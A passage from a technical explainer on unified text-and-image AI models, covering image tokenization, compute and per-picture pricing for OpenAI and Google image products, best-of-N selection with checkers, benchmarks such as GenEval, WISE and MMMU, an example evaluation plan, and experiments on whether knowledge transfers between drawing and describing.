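$$24nd^2+4n^2d=24nd^2\left(1+\frac{n}{6d}\right)$$

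The first term covers the feed-forward layer and the other steps that process each token on its own. The second covers attention's comparisons between tokens and grows with the square of $n$. With $d=4{,}096$, the second term is 4% of the first at 1,024 tokens and 67% at 16,384.

A picture also takes up room in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 has a window of 65,536 tokens, according to *Nano Banana 2.1 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The table shows how many pictures would fit in a window of that size with no text.

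| Picture | Pixels per token | Tokens | Pairs of tokens to compare | Computation per pass (first row = 1) | Pictures in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 | 64 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 16 × 16 | 4,096 | 17 million | 4.5 | 16 |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 32 × 32 | 4,096 | 17 million | 4.5 | 16 |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 16 × 16 | 16,384 | 268 million | 25.6 | 4 |

The last column matters most for editing. In the bottom row, a photo of a cat and three edited versions fill the context window, so the program has to drop or shrink earlier pictures before the user can ask for a fourth edit.

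How many times the network processes these tokens depends on the output method. An autoregressive model processes each image token once, one at a time, so 1,024 tokens take 1,024 steps. A flow-matching model with 25 denoising steps, each run once with the prompt and once without it for guidance, processes all 1,024 tokens 50 times. It does about 50 times as much arithmetic, but may still finish sooner because a graphics processor can handle all the tokens of a pass in parallel.

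### How many tokens a picture needs

Most image tokenizers use a fixed grid, so a patch of blue sky gets as many tokens as a face of the same size. Yu, Weber and colleagues removed the grid in *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (2024). Their tokenizer, TiTok, adds a short list of extra vectors to the image patches, which collect information from the whole image through attention. It then discards the patches and rounds the extra vectors to discrete codes.

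They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) on 256-pixel pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photos sorted into a thousand classes. Reconstruction FID compares the originals with versions rebuilt from the codes. Generation FID compares real pictures with new ones that a generator produced using those codes. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Tokenizer | Tokens per picture | Reconstruction FID | Generation FID |
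|---|---|---|---|
| TiTok, large | 32 | 2.21 | 2.77 |
| TiTok, base | 64 | 1.70 | 2.48 |
| TiTok, small | 128 | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| MaskGIT, an earlier grid model | 256 | 2.28 | 6.18 |

Reconstruction stopped improving at 64 tokens in this table, but the versions with more tokens also had smaller networks, which probably hides some of the benefit of the extra tokens. Yu and colleagues tested different lengths and found that reconstruction improved little beyond 128 tokens.

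A variable-length code lets the user choose how many tokens to use for each image. *FlexTok* (Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer that represents a 256×256-pixel image with anywhere from 1 to 256 tokens. During training, the program cuts the token list off at a random point, and a flow-matching decoder rebuilds the image from the tokens that remain. Because the early tokens remain most often, the tokenizer learns to put the most important information in them. The first few tokens might record that the image shows a dog on grass, and later ones the dog's pose and markings and the details of the background.

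When given only a class name such as "golden retriever", a generator using FlexTok kept its FID below 2 at every length tested from 8 to 128 tokens, so the benefit of adding tokens levelled off very early. More tokens did help with detailed text prompts, and Bachmann and colleagues concluded that the right number depends on how complex the request is.

These scores make short codes look better than many users would find them. FlexTok has about 64,000 codes, so each token carries about 16 bits, and eight tokens carry 16 bytes. That is too little to describe a particular dog, so the decoder fills in a plausible coat, face and lawn. This can still produce a good FID score, because FID doesn't measure whether each picture matches its original. But it won't satisfy someone who wants their own dog in a hat rather than any golden retriever. ImageNet photos also mostly show one main object and rarely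 contain much writing, so a flat curve on ImageNet is weak evidence about our planet poster.

More tokens can make a picture worse, because the model has to predict a longer sequence correctly. Li and colleagues saw this with the two-encoder version of Manzano. Builders should test reconstruction and generation separately. If the decoder can't rebuild legible labels from the tokens of a real poster, the image needs more tokens. If it can, but the model's own posters still have garbled labels, more tokens probably won't help, though better training might.

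Extra denoising steps have an even clearer limit. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that the gains typically flatten after a few dozen steps. The steps follow a path from noise to a picture, and once they are small enough to follow it closely, smaller ones produce nearly the same picture. Ma and colleagues gained more from additional computation by searching for better starting noise, which is a form of generating several candidates.

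### Reasoning before drawing

A unified model can write about a picture before drawing it. For the planet poster, it could write "Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune" and add that they go from left to right. The image tokens can then attend to this text as they would to a better prompt from the user.

On WISE, a benchmark of factual knowledge in pictures, BAGEL scored 0.52 when it drew immediately and 0.70 when it wrote its reasoning first. The weights were the same in both cases, so much of the knowledge was already in the model, but the model didn't use it in the picture without writing first. On GenEval, rewriting the prompts with a language model raised BAGEL's score from 0.82 to 0.88. The two benchmarks use different scales, but we would expect a smaller gain on GenEval because a prompt like "a red apple to the left of a blue cup" leaves little to work out.

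Reasoning text also takes little compute. A 300-word plan is about 400 tokens, about a tenth of the 4,096 image tokens in the middle rows of the cost table. With flow matching, the plan's share of the compute is even smaller, because the model generates the plan once but processes the image tokens at every step.

In many systems, a program switches the model from writing text to generating an image. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) trained a model to make that switch itself. It scored examples the model had generated and trained the model to favour the better ones. Examples aimed at the model's known weaknesses worked better than a broad collection of captioned images. The model improved on four benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence that reasoning helps than BAGEL's comparison, because the model received extra training as well as the chance to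 write first.

Reasoning can't add more detail than the image tokens can encode, and a wrong plan makes a wrong picture more likely. The plan may also add things the user didn't ask for. If someone asks for "a cat in a hat" and the plan specifies a Victorian drawing room, the picture may score well for beauty and still annoy the user.

OpenAI has built this kind of planning into its products. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) described a thinking mode that does web research and plans layouts. Web research can supply facts that the model's weights don't contain, such as the line-up of next month's concert. Even if such reasoning improves the picture, people may not be able to use it to monitor the model.

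### Several candidates and a checker

Drawing several pictures and keeping the best is called best-of-N selection. If each picture is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ is right is

$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

Four candidates give a 94% chance of at least one success when $p=0.5$, but only an 8% chance when $p=0.02$. So best-of-N works well for things the model already gets right about half the time, and poorly for things it almost never gets right.

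Someone or something also has to pick the right candidate. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right pictures and 20% of wrong ones, and the program returns any picture that passes. However many candidates the model draws, the chance that the returned picture is right can't rise above

$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p+0.2(1-p)}$$

For $p=0.5$ this is 82%. Past the first few candidates, a better checker is therefore worth more than a larger $N$.

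A unified model can check its own images against the prompt. Tian, Gao and colleagues trained one to do this step by step in *UniGen*. The model generates several candidates and reasons through whether each one matches the prompt, and then the program selects the best. For the cat, it might check whether there is a cat, whether it is a grey tabby, and whether the hat is on its head. Checking each requirement separately makes the model less likely to accept an attractive picture that misses one.

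Tian and colleagues report that selection significantly improved UniGen's pictures. The model's final scores were 0.78 on GenEval and 85.19 on DPG-Bench, but these also reflect several stages of training, so selection accounts for only part of them. Self-checking has the same weakness as the self-scored reward that Pan and colleagues used in training, because the model will approve any mistake it can't detect.

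Extra checking does not always help. In *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried scoring unfinished pictures so that the program could abandon bad ones early. This worked less well than scoring finished pictures, because early drafts were too blurry to judge and the clearer, later ones looked too similar for the scores to separate them. The researchers then trained a checker that first decides whether a draft is clear enough to judge. Together with further training of the model, this raised the GenEval score of Show-o, an open unified model, by 24 points.

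The choice of checker also determines which qualities improve. Ma and colleagues found that selecting pictures for beauty made them match their prompts slightly less well, while selecting for prompt match made them slightly less attractive.

Unlike best-of-N, checking and revising a draft starts each new attempt from the last one. This suits a poster with one misspelt label, where a fresh attempt might fix the label but break something else. However, details can drift with every edit. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* recommends asking for one change at a time and repeating what must stay the same. If part of a picture must stay identical pixel for pixel, OpenAI advises pasting the edited region into the original, which uses no image tokens.

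thehuman2ai's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with text generation and thinking* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a product that combines several of these methods. According to that account, Images 2.0 searches the web, generates several candidates and verifies the result against the prompt. A user who pays for one picture may therefore be paying for reasoning and rejected drafts too.

### Tokens and prices in OpenAI's products

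In OpenAI's image models before GPT Image 2, the quality setting changes the number of tokens used for each image. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, explains that these models first produce "specialized image tokens", and that time and cost are proportional to their number. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image takes 272 tokens at low quality, 1,056 at medium and 4,160 at high.

These numbers are exactly $16\times17$, $32\times33$ and $64\times65$. The counts for portrait and landscape pictures also match a grid with one extra token per row. If the extra tokens do mark rows, each image token covered a square 64 pixels wide at low quality, 32 at medium and 16 at high. The quality setting changed how much the picture was compressed but not its size. This also fits the view that GPT-4o generates images with a token-sequence model.

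GPT Image 2 doesn't follow such a simple rule. At high quality, OpenAI charges $0.211 for a 1,024-pixel square but only $0.165 for a picture of 1,536 by 1,024 pixels, which has 50% more pixels. Image output costs $30 per million tokens, so the token counts for the square follow from the prices:

| GPT Image 2, 1,024 × 1,024 | Price per picture | Approximate output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.006 | 200 |
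| Medium | $0.053 | 1,770 |
| High | $0.211 | 7,030 |

A thousand images therefore cost about $6 at the lowest setting and $211 at the highest, which is 35 times as much. Prompts and uploaded photos cost extra.

GPT Image 2.5, released in September 2026, has the same token price as GPT Image 2 but adds two settings above high, called "xhigh" and "max". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes two versions: Flare, the default for most uses, and Sunburst, which is more precise but slower. Moda, which sells a design tool, compared prices on the hosting service fal and found that Flare's high setting costs a quarter of what GPT Image 2's did, while Flare's max setting costs the same as GPT Image 2's high. GPT Image 2's high setting cost $0.211, and a quarter of that is about $0.053, the price of its medium setting. Anyone who switches from GPT Image 2 to Flare and keeps the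 setting on high is therefore probably buying far fewer tokens per image.

Fewer tokens may be enough. In Moda's small test, Flare wrote the text correctly at every quality level. OpenAI suggests comparing the medium and high settings when an image has small text, dense information or several fonts, and warns that a higher setting doesn't guarantee a better result for every prompt.

OpenAI released Images 2.6, the newest version, on 4 November 2026. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it generates images 50% faster than before, and that Flare can produce a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. Artlist (2026), which resells access to Images 2.6, lists low, medium and high settings for both quality and reasoning. It charges 50 credits for a low-quality picture at 1K or 2K (about 1,000 or 2,000 pixels on a side) and 90 at 4K.

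Developers can also use these models in a conversation with one of OpenAI's main language models, which calls the image model as a tool. They then pay for the language model's tokens as well as the image, so the image model's token count alone understates the budget for each image.

### Tokens and prices in Google's products

Google charges by image resolution. apiyis, a reseller that reproduces Google's price table, gives these figures for Nano Banana 2. They match the $60 per million image tokens that The Rogue Marketing (2026) reports.

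| Nano Banana 2 | Tokens | Price per picture | Pixels per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 747 | $0.045 | 351 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,120 | $0.067 | 936 |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 1,680 | $0.101 | 2,497 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 2,520 | $0.151 | 6,658 |

The largest picture has 64 times as many pixels as the smallest but only 3.4 times as many tokens. Each time the number of pixels quadruples, the number of tokens grows by exactly half, whereas an ordinary grid would need four times as many. The exact factor of 1.5 looks more like a pricing rule than a count of what the network processes, though Google may use a much stronger compressor for large pictures, or draw a smaller picture and enlarge it.

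A reply to David's question on Google's developer forum, *Pricing of nano banana?*, quotes Google's price list for Nano Banana Pro. A 1K or 2K image takes 1,120 tokens and costs $0.134, while a 4K image takes 2,000 tokens and costs $0.24. At 1K, Pro uses as many tokens as Nano Banana 2 but costs twice as much.

Actual token counts can differ from the listed ones. In *I am confused on pricing for Nano Banana Pro*, another forum user reported 1,850 to 2,000 output tokens for 1K pictures, with thought tokens counted separately. If Google billed all 2,000 at the listed rate, the picture would cost $0.24. Developers should therefore budget from the usage figures returned with each request, as OpenAI recommends.

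Google replaced both models with Nano Banana 2.1 in October 2026. *Nano Banana 2.1 API Pricing & Speed* lists an output price of $7.50 per million tokens. This is probably the rate for text, since Google charged eight times as much for image tokens in Nano Banana 2.

Tokens are not comparable across products, because a token may cover a different area, carry a different number of bits, or be only a unit for billing. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image uses 1,120 tokens and costs $0.067 with Nano Banana 2, while one from GPT Image 2 uses about 1,770 tokens and costs $0.053. Buyers can't tell from these figures which picture is better. It is more useful to compare pictures made from the same prompts, at settings that cost about the same or take about the same time.

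### The cost of a picture someone can use

OpenAI's guide recommends measuring the cost per accepted image. If each attempt costs $c$ to draw and $k$ to check, and a share $q$ of attempts is good enough, the average cost is

$$\frac{c+k}{q}$$

Suppose that for our planet poster, 20% of GPT Image 2's low-quality pictures are good enough, and 90% of its high-quality ones. Ignoring the cost of checking, a usable poster costs an average of $0.03 at low quality and $0.23 at high. If a person spends ten cents' worth of time checking each attempt, those costs rise to $0.53 and $0.35, making high quality cheaper. These acceptance rates are invented, and a builder would have to measure them on real requests. Automatic checking makes it more attractive to generate many low-quality attempts, provided the checker can read the labels.

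## Measuring the quality of text and images

The cost of a usable picture depends on how many of the generated pictures someone accepts, so a builder needs a reliable way to judge which ones are good enough. Judging them gets harder as the products improve, because the remaining errors are easier to miss, such as one wrong label among 36 or a chart line that moved slightly during an edit.

### What the best products can do

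OpenAI announced on 4 November 2026 that people create 4 billion images a week with its models, up from the more than 3 billion it reported in September. These totals presumably include drafts that people threw away, so they measure use rather than satisfaction.

Image models can now write long, legible text. For its December 2025 release, OpenAI showed two demanding prompts. One asked for six rows of six named objects, including a subway token, a Canada goose and the word "miracle". The other asked for a newspaper page that kept every word and number of a long announcement. Both make good test items because anyone can check the result against the prompt. Some models still had trouble with small text in early 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for Nano Banana 2, lists blurry small text, poor long paragraphs and occasional confusion between left and right as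 known weaknesses. Gangwar reports Google's claim that Nano Banana 2's successor, Nano Banana 2.1, writes text more accurately in both new and edited images.

OpenAI says Images 2.5 is better at changing only what the user asked for when editing an image, and at keeping earlier changes through a long conversation. Google says Nano Banana 2.1 makes fewer unrequested changes. Neither company gives a failure rate. In one outside trial, the software developer Simon Willison gave GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst a line chart and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart. The result had a readable title and axes, and a raccoon in a lab coat beside three books with legible titles. Judging the edit properly would also require checking that the line still passes through the same values.

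To write an illustrated answer, a model must decide where pictures belong and what each should show. *Wan-Weaver*, by Xing, Jiang and colleagues, describes a model from Alibaba that splits this work between two sets of weights linked by attention. A planner writes the text and, wherever a picture should go, a detailed description of it. A visualizer then draws the picture from that description, the surrounding context and any earlier pictures. The team trained the planner on documents in which descriptions replaced the pictures, so they needed no real illustrated documents. One sample is an article about ramen with a photo for each section.

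### What preference votes measure

Independent rankings rely on blind votes. A voter sees two pictures made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and picks one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of votes for model A is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After the September release of GPT Image 2.5, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranked the model's Sunburst version first with a score of 1195, with a 95% margin of ±9 points, based on 13,645 votes. The table converts some of the score gaps between models into expected votes. GPT Image 2 is the developer name for ChatGPT Images 2.0.

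| Comparison | Elo gap | Expected share of votes for the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Sunburst and Flare, the two versions of GPT Image 2.5 | 6 | 51% |
| Sunburst and GPT Image 2 | 24 | 53% |
| Sunburst and Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 42 | 56% |
| GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, Artificial Analysis | 84 | 62% |
| GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, Image Arena at launch | 242 | 80% |

Voters only slightly prefer one top model over another. Sunburst costs three and a half times as much per picture as Grok Imagine Image 2.0, but voters would prefer Grok's picture 44% of the time.

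The last two rows compare the same two models on different sites, which have different voters and prompts. The 242-point lead that The Next Web reported came from the first 12 hours after launch. Even on one site, ratings are comparable only within a single snapshot. GPT Image 2 had a rating of 1339 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis board and 1171 on the later one, although its weights presumably hadn't changed.

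A maker's own ranking can also differ from an outside one. In Google DeepMind's human comparisons, Nano Banana 2 beat GPT Image 1.5 on overall preference by 26 points, while on Artificial Analysis it was 10 points behind. Results also depend on what raters are asked to judge. When Google's raters judged visual quality alone, the lead grew to 154 points. Google's older Nano Banana Pro beat the newer model at combining up to three input pictures, 1056 to 1016, so a single overall rating would mislead a buyer who mostly combines product photos.

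### Tests of generation

Benchmarks measure more specific abilities than human votes do. GenEval has 553 short prompts in six groups: single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colours, positions, and pairs of objects in different colours. A typical prompt would be "a photo of a red apple and a green cup". The model draws four pictures for each prompt. An object detector looks for the apple and the cup, a second network identifies their colours, and a picture passes only if everything matches the prompt. The final score is the average of the six group scores.

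DPG-Bench uses 1,065 prompts, each a dense paragraph. One might describe an old man with a grey beard on a green bench while two sparrows eat crumbs at his feet. The test breaks this into questions such as "Is there a man?" and "Is his beard grey?", and a visual question-answering model answers them by examining the generated image. If there is no man, the question about his beard counts as failed too. The score is the share of questions passed, which some papers give out of 1 and others out of 100.

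WISE tests facts. Its 1,000 prompts leave out the thing to draw, as in "Einstein's favorite musical instrument", where the picture should show a violin. GPT-4o marks each picture from 0 to 2 for consistency with the intended answer ($C$), realism ($R$) and aesthetic quality ($A$), and the score is

$$\frac{0.7C+0.2R+0.1A}{2}$$

On WISE, a beautiful, realistic image of a piano gets $C=0$ for consistency if the prompt called for a different object, but $R=2$ for realism and $A=2$ for aesthetic quality, for a score of 0.30. A generator without the knowledge a prompt requires can therefore score 0.30 by drawing well, so it helps to subtract that amount when reading WISE scores.

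The Fréchet inception distance (FID) has no individual items. A network called Inception turns each real and each generated picture into 2,048 numbers. The program then compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two collections:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

If each picture is described by a single number, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For example, if real pictures have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and generated ones have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the distance is $0.25+0.04=0.29$. FID rises when a model's pictures look unnatural or too alike. But it doesn't measure whether pictures match their prompts, so it wouldn't change if the generated pictures were shuffled among the prompts and requests for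 cats returned lorries.

### Tests of reading pictures

MMMU contains about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. A question might show a circuit diagram and ask for the current through one resistor, with four options. Text-only models could answer many of the questions without the images, so a harder version, MMMU-Pro, drops those questions and raises the number of options to as many as ten. When MMMU-Pro was released in 2024, models scored 17 to 27 percentage points lower on it than on MMMU.

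Other test sets cover narrower skills. ChartQA consists of questions about charts, such as how much taller one bar is than another, and its scoring accepts any number within 5% of the correct one. This tolerance is sensible for reading a bar's height but too loose for years, since 1950 would be accepted when the correct answer is 2010.

Several of these tests were close to their ceilings by the end of 2025:

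| Test | High score by the end of 2025 | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after extra training | Almost none |
| DPG-Bench | 88.3 out of 100, Qwen-Image | Little |
| WISE | 0.80, GPT-4o's image generation | Some |
| MMMU | 84.2%, GPT-5 | Little; human experts scored 76% to 89% |
| MMMU-Pro | 81.0%, Gemini 3 Pro | Some |
| ImgEdit (editing) | 4.51 out of 5, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | Little |

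Newer models very probably score higher, but OpenAI and Google tend to publish preference ratings for their image products instead of GenEval or DPG-Bench scores.

A model with a nearly perfect score can still be unreliable. If it has an independent 97% chance of being right on each try, it will get five in a row right only about 86% of the time. Testing each question only once doesn't measure this consistency.

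Mistakes in reading images also affect tests of image generation, because DPG-Bench and WISE both use a vision-language model to grade the images. If the model fails to detect a sixth finger on a hand, the image loses no marks for it.

### Tests of edits, conversations and illustrated answers

An editing test gives the model a picture and an instruction, such as a photo of a cat and "add a hat". In ImgEdit, GPT-4o scores each result from 1 to 5 on how well it follows the instruction, how natural the edit looks and how well it preserves detail. The last two scores can't exceed the first, because otherwise a model could return the original photo unchanged and get the top score for preserving detail.

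Testing a model's memory takes a conversation of several turns, not a single edit. *ChatUMM* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate training conversations that would work just as well for writing tests. It classifies each conversation by what the user supplies, what the model returns, what earlier material the last request depends on, and how many turns back that material is. It also inserts unrelated turns as distractions. For example, a user might ask for a golden retriever on a table, then a white cat on an open notebook, then ask an unrelated question, and finally ask for the dog and the cat together in one picture. A tester would check whether both animals kept their markings, then repeat the item with more distractions to see how many it takes before the model gets the markings wrong.

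Testing is least settled for illustrated answers. Xing and colleagues built WeaverBench, a benchmark of everyday requests for such answers. One request in their paper includes a photo of lavender children's loungewear and asks for a parenting article with three pictures, of a calm morning, active indoor play and garment care. A grader has to count the pictures, check that each one fits the surrounding text and shows the same garment, and judge the writing. A single overall score can hide a failure in any of these. Xing and colleagues report that Wan-Weaver performs on a par with Google's Nano Banana, but they built both Wan-Weaver and the benchmark, and Google has since replaced that version of Nano Banana several times.

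### How good scores mislead

An automatic grader can go out of date. GenEval scores images with an object detector, and its scores matched human judgements well when the test came out in 2023. Two years later, Kamath and colleagues found in *GenEval 2* that the original test's scores for current models differed from human judgements by as much as 17.7 percentage points, which is larger than any difference between leading models.

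Training on material that resembles the test inflates scores further. The 0.95 on GenEval comes from *Flow-GRPO* (Liu et al., 2025), which used reinforcement learning to improve an ordinary image generator that had scored 0.63. It generated new training prompts from GenEval's own templates and used GenEval's grader as the reward. This is a legitimate demonstration of the training method, and the test prompts weren't in the training set. But the resulting model outscored GPT-4o's image generation, which got 0.84, and few users would have chosen it over GPT-4o. A quick check is to write a hundred new prompts that test the same skills in different words and see how far the score drops.

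Galleries of samples are worse evidence than benchmarks because the samples can be hand-picked. OpenAI labelled some pictures in its March 2025 launch post "best of 8", which was more candid than most companies are. If a model gets a hard prompt right only a quarter of the time, it has a $1-0.75^8$, or 90%, chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. A page of nearly flawless samples can therefore come from a model that usually fails. Even ten successes in a row with no selection are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

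A model's writing can deteriorate without anyone noticing, because image leaderboards don't measure it. DeepSeek's report on Janus-Pro gives scores for picture questions and image generation, but none for a text-only test. Graders who look only at pictures also miss small errors in text. In one sample conversation in *ChatUMM*, the user asks for a boy with fair skin and a description of the image, and the model describes his skin as olive, so either the picture or the description must be wrong. The best protection is to give the finished unified model the same text tests as the language model it started from.

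### Unified models and specialised ones

BAGEL, a unified model released in May 2025, is convenient to compare with specialised systems because researchers have tested it on many benchmarks. It uses about 7 billion parameters per token but has 14 billion in total, so comparisons based on the smaller number slightly favour it.

| Test | Unified model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | BAGEL, 55.3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 58.6 |
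| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | BAGEL, 73.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 68.2 |
| GenEval, original prompts | BAGEL, 0.82 | FLUX.1-dev, 0.66 |
| WISE | BAGEL, 0.52, or 0.70 with written reasoning | FLUX.1-dev, 0.50 |
| ImgEdit | SenseNova-U1, 3.91 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, 4.51 |

Unified and specialised models are about equally good at understanding images. Unified models do best at generating images that require factual knowledge or reasoning, as BAGEL's gain from written reasoning suggests. An ordinary image generator can also gain this advantage if a separate language model rewrites its prompt. Specialised editing models are clearly better at changing one thing in an image while leaving the rest unchanged.

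It is harder to tell whether unified models lead among commercial products, because the top models on Artificial Analysis are OpenAI's, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether they are unified. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced in August that the company's image generator had overtaken Google's and gained 91 Elo points on text rendering over its previous version. So a company can rank near the top for image generation without a unified model. For long documents, code or difficult reasoning, a general language model is still the safer choice, and developers can have it call an image model as a tool. The case for a unified model is strongest in tasks that alternate between text and images, but those tasks also have the weakest tests.

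### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a team has added image generation to an open language model and wants to know whether the result is good enough to release. It writes its own items, keeps them private, and runs this plan:

| Part | Items | Runs of each | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from text: dense lettering, layouts, facts | 160 | 4 | Text recognition for lettering, a yes-or-no checklist for the rest |
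| Edits, half of them referring several turns back | 100 | 4 | Checklist, plus a pixel comparison outside the edited area |
| Two or three reference pictures combined | 60 | 4 | People compare each subject with its photo |
| Illustrated answers | 80 | 4 | Checklist for the pictures, people for the writing |
| Questions about pictures | 400 | 4 | Exact answers |
| Text-only questions | 1,000 | 1 | Exact answers, compared with the original language model |

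The first four parts have 400 items and 1,600 results. Those results are not 1,600 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that fails an item once is likely to fail it again. With $n$ items, $m$ runs of each, a success rate of $p$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same item, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

For $p=0.8$ and $\rho=0.5$, this gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points either way. Running each item once would give 3.9 points, and running 1,600 different items once each would give 2.0. New items therefore improve the accuracy of the average more than repeat runs do. The margin is wider for the smaller groups, at 8 points for the 60 reference-picture items.

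The repeated runs measure consistency, so the team should report the share of items on which all four runs succeeded, alongside the average success rate. With an average of 80%, that share would be about 41% if failures were independent and equally likely on every item, and 80% if the same items failed every time. The difference matters because drawing several candidates helps only with random failures.

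People should also grade 200 of the automatically graded results without seeing the automatic verdict. Suppose they find that the grader accepts 90% of good results and 20% of bad ones. If it passes a share $o$ of all results, the true success rate is about

$$p=\frac{o-0.2}{0.9-0.2}$$

An observed pass rate of 76% then corresponds to a true rate of 80%, and 62% corresponds to 60%, so without correction a 20-point difference between two models appears as 14 points. The correction also widens the margin of error. If this grader marked all 1,600 results, the margin would grow from 3.1 points to about 4.7, and somewhat more once the team allows for uncertainty in its estimate of the grader's errors.

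The text-only questions need a larger sample because adding images is likely to reduce text quality only slightly. The original and unified models answer the same questions, so the difference in their scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the original is right and the unified model wrong on 5% of the questions, and the reverse is true on 3%, for a net drop of 2 points. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is 1.7 points, just small enough to detect the drop. With 400, it would be 2.8 points, and the team could easily conclude that adding images had not harmed the model's writing.

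## Testing whether knowledge passes between text and images

A model can do well on separate tests of text and images but still get different facts right in each. For example, it might draw a famous building correctly but describe it wrongly. Testers need to check for this because one of the main hopes for unified models is that learning to draw and learning to describe will improve each other.

### Why the two tasks might help each other

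The best argument that learning to draw could improve a model's text answers is that captions leave out details that images show. A caption may give only a building's name, while the photo also shows how many floors it has and what shape its windows are. A model trained only to predict the caption can ignore these details, but a model trained to draw the building from its name can't, because drawing them wrong raises its loss. If the same weights also answer questions, the model might then be able to tell a user how many floors the building has, even if no text in its training data gave the number.

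Training on text could help a model make pictures in a similar way. Niu and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a flower that people commonly give on Mother's Day. To draw a carnation, the model needs a fact it probably learned from text. BAGEL scores higher on WISE when it writes its reasoning first, which suggests that such facts can reach the picture. Shared weights make this possible but don't guarantee it, because the model could still store what it learns from each task in a form it can't use for the other.

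### What each task adds to the others

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested each direction separately. The researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of one task, then repeated the run with 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens of another task added.

| Data added | Effect on text | Effect on questions about pictures | Effect on image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Better on all four groups of tests | Better |
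| Understanding | Slightly worse | – | Better |
| Generation | Small changes up and down | Small changes up and down | – |

Longer training alone can't explain the gains, because adding generation data lengthened the runs just as much and brought no clear benefit. The pattern held for all four kinds of image token the researchers tried. This pattern is why they recommended giving generation only a small share of the data mixture.

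The gains are weaker evidence that knowledge passes between tasks. Training on text improved image generation even when the model had no prompt, and the paper suggests that a network trained on language learns something about the structure of the world that also applies to pictures. But training on strings like "aaaa", which contain no facts about the world, helped more than training on real web pages did.

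A simpler explanation for the gain on picture questions is that those models started from scratch and, without added text, learned language only from captions, so they read poorly and answered poorly as a result. The understanding data may have helped generation partly because it contained more pictures.

The finding that generation hardly helps the other tasks comes from fairly small models, and according to the paper, much larger ones might behave differently. The finding also depends on the tests, because most standard questions about pictures can be answered from the general content of the image, without the exact shapes and shades that a model has to learn in order to draw.

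### Removing one concept from one task

To find out which knowledge passes between tasks, the researchers needed to control everything the model saw. They rendered about a million simple scenes with one to seven objects, such as a red cube behind a small cylinder, and trained models to draw the scenes, caption them and answer questions about them. In each run they removed one concept, such as the colour yellow, from either the images the model learned to draw or the captions and questions it learned from. They compared each model with one that had seen the concept in both and one that had never seen it.

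Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. A model that could answer questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing them than a model that had never seen yellow. Spatial relations, sizes and counts transferred partly from understanding to generation. A model that had only read about objects at the "front-left" could sometimes place one there. From generation to understanding, only counting improved, and only slightly.

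The difference probably arises because drawing a new colour requires an output the model has never produced, while drawing a new arrangement only requires putting familiar objects in different places. The test of understanding was also rather strict, because the model scored only if it wrote "yellow", a word that had never appeared in any answer it trained on. A multiple-choice question might have revealed knowledge that this test missed.

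A follow-up experiment did find such hidden knowledge. The researchers put the missing colour or shape back into the training data and tested the models every 200 steps for 2,000 steps. Models that had already drawn the colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than models that had never seen it, and their accuracy averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher across these tests. Earlier practice at answering questions about a colour did not help models learn to draw it faster, and for shapes it helped only a little. Drawing therefore seems to teach a model something useful about colours and shapes, but the model needs further training before it can use that knowledge to answer questions.

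### Drawing from memory what the model can't describe

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a commercial product. They use "modal aphasia" to mean a model's failure to describe in words what it can draw accurately from memory. The name comes from aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a brain injury.

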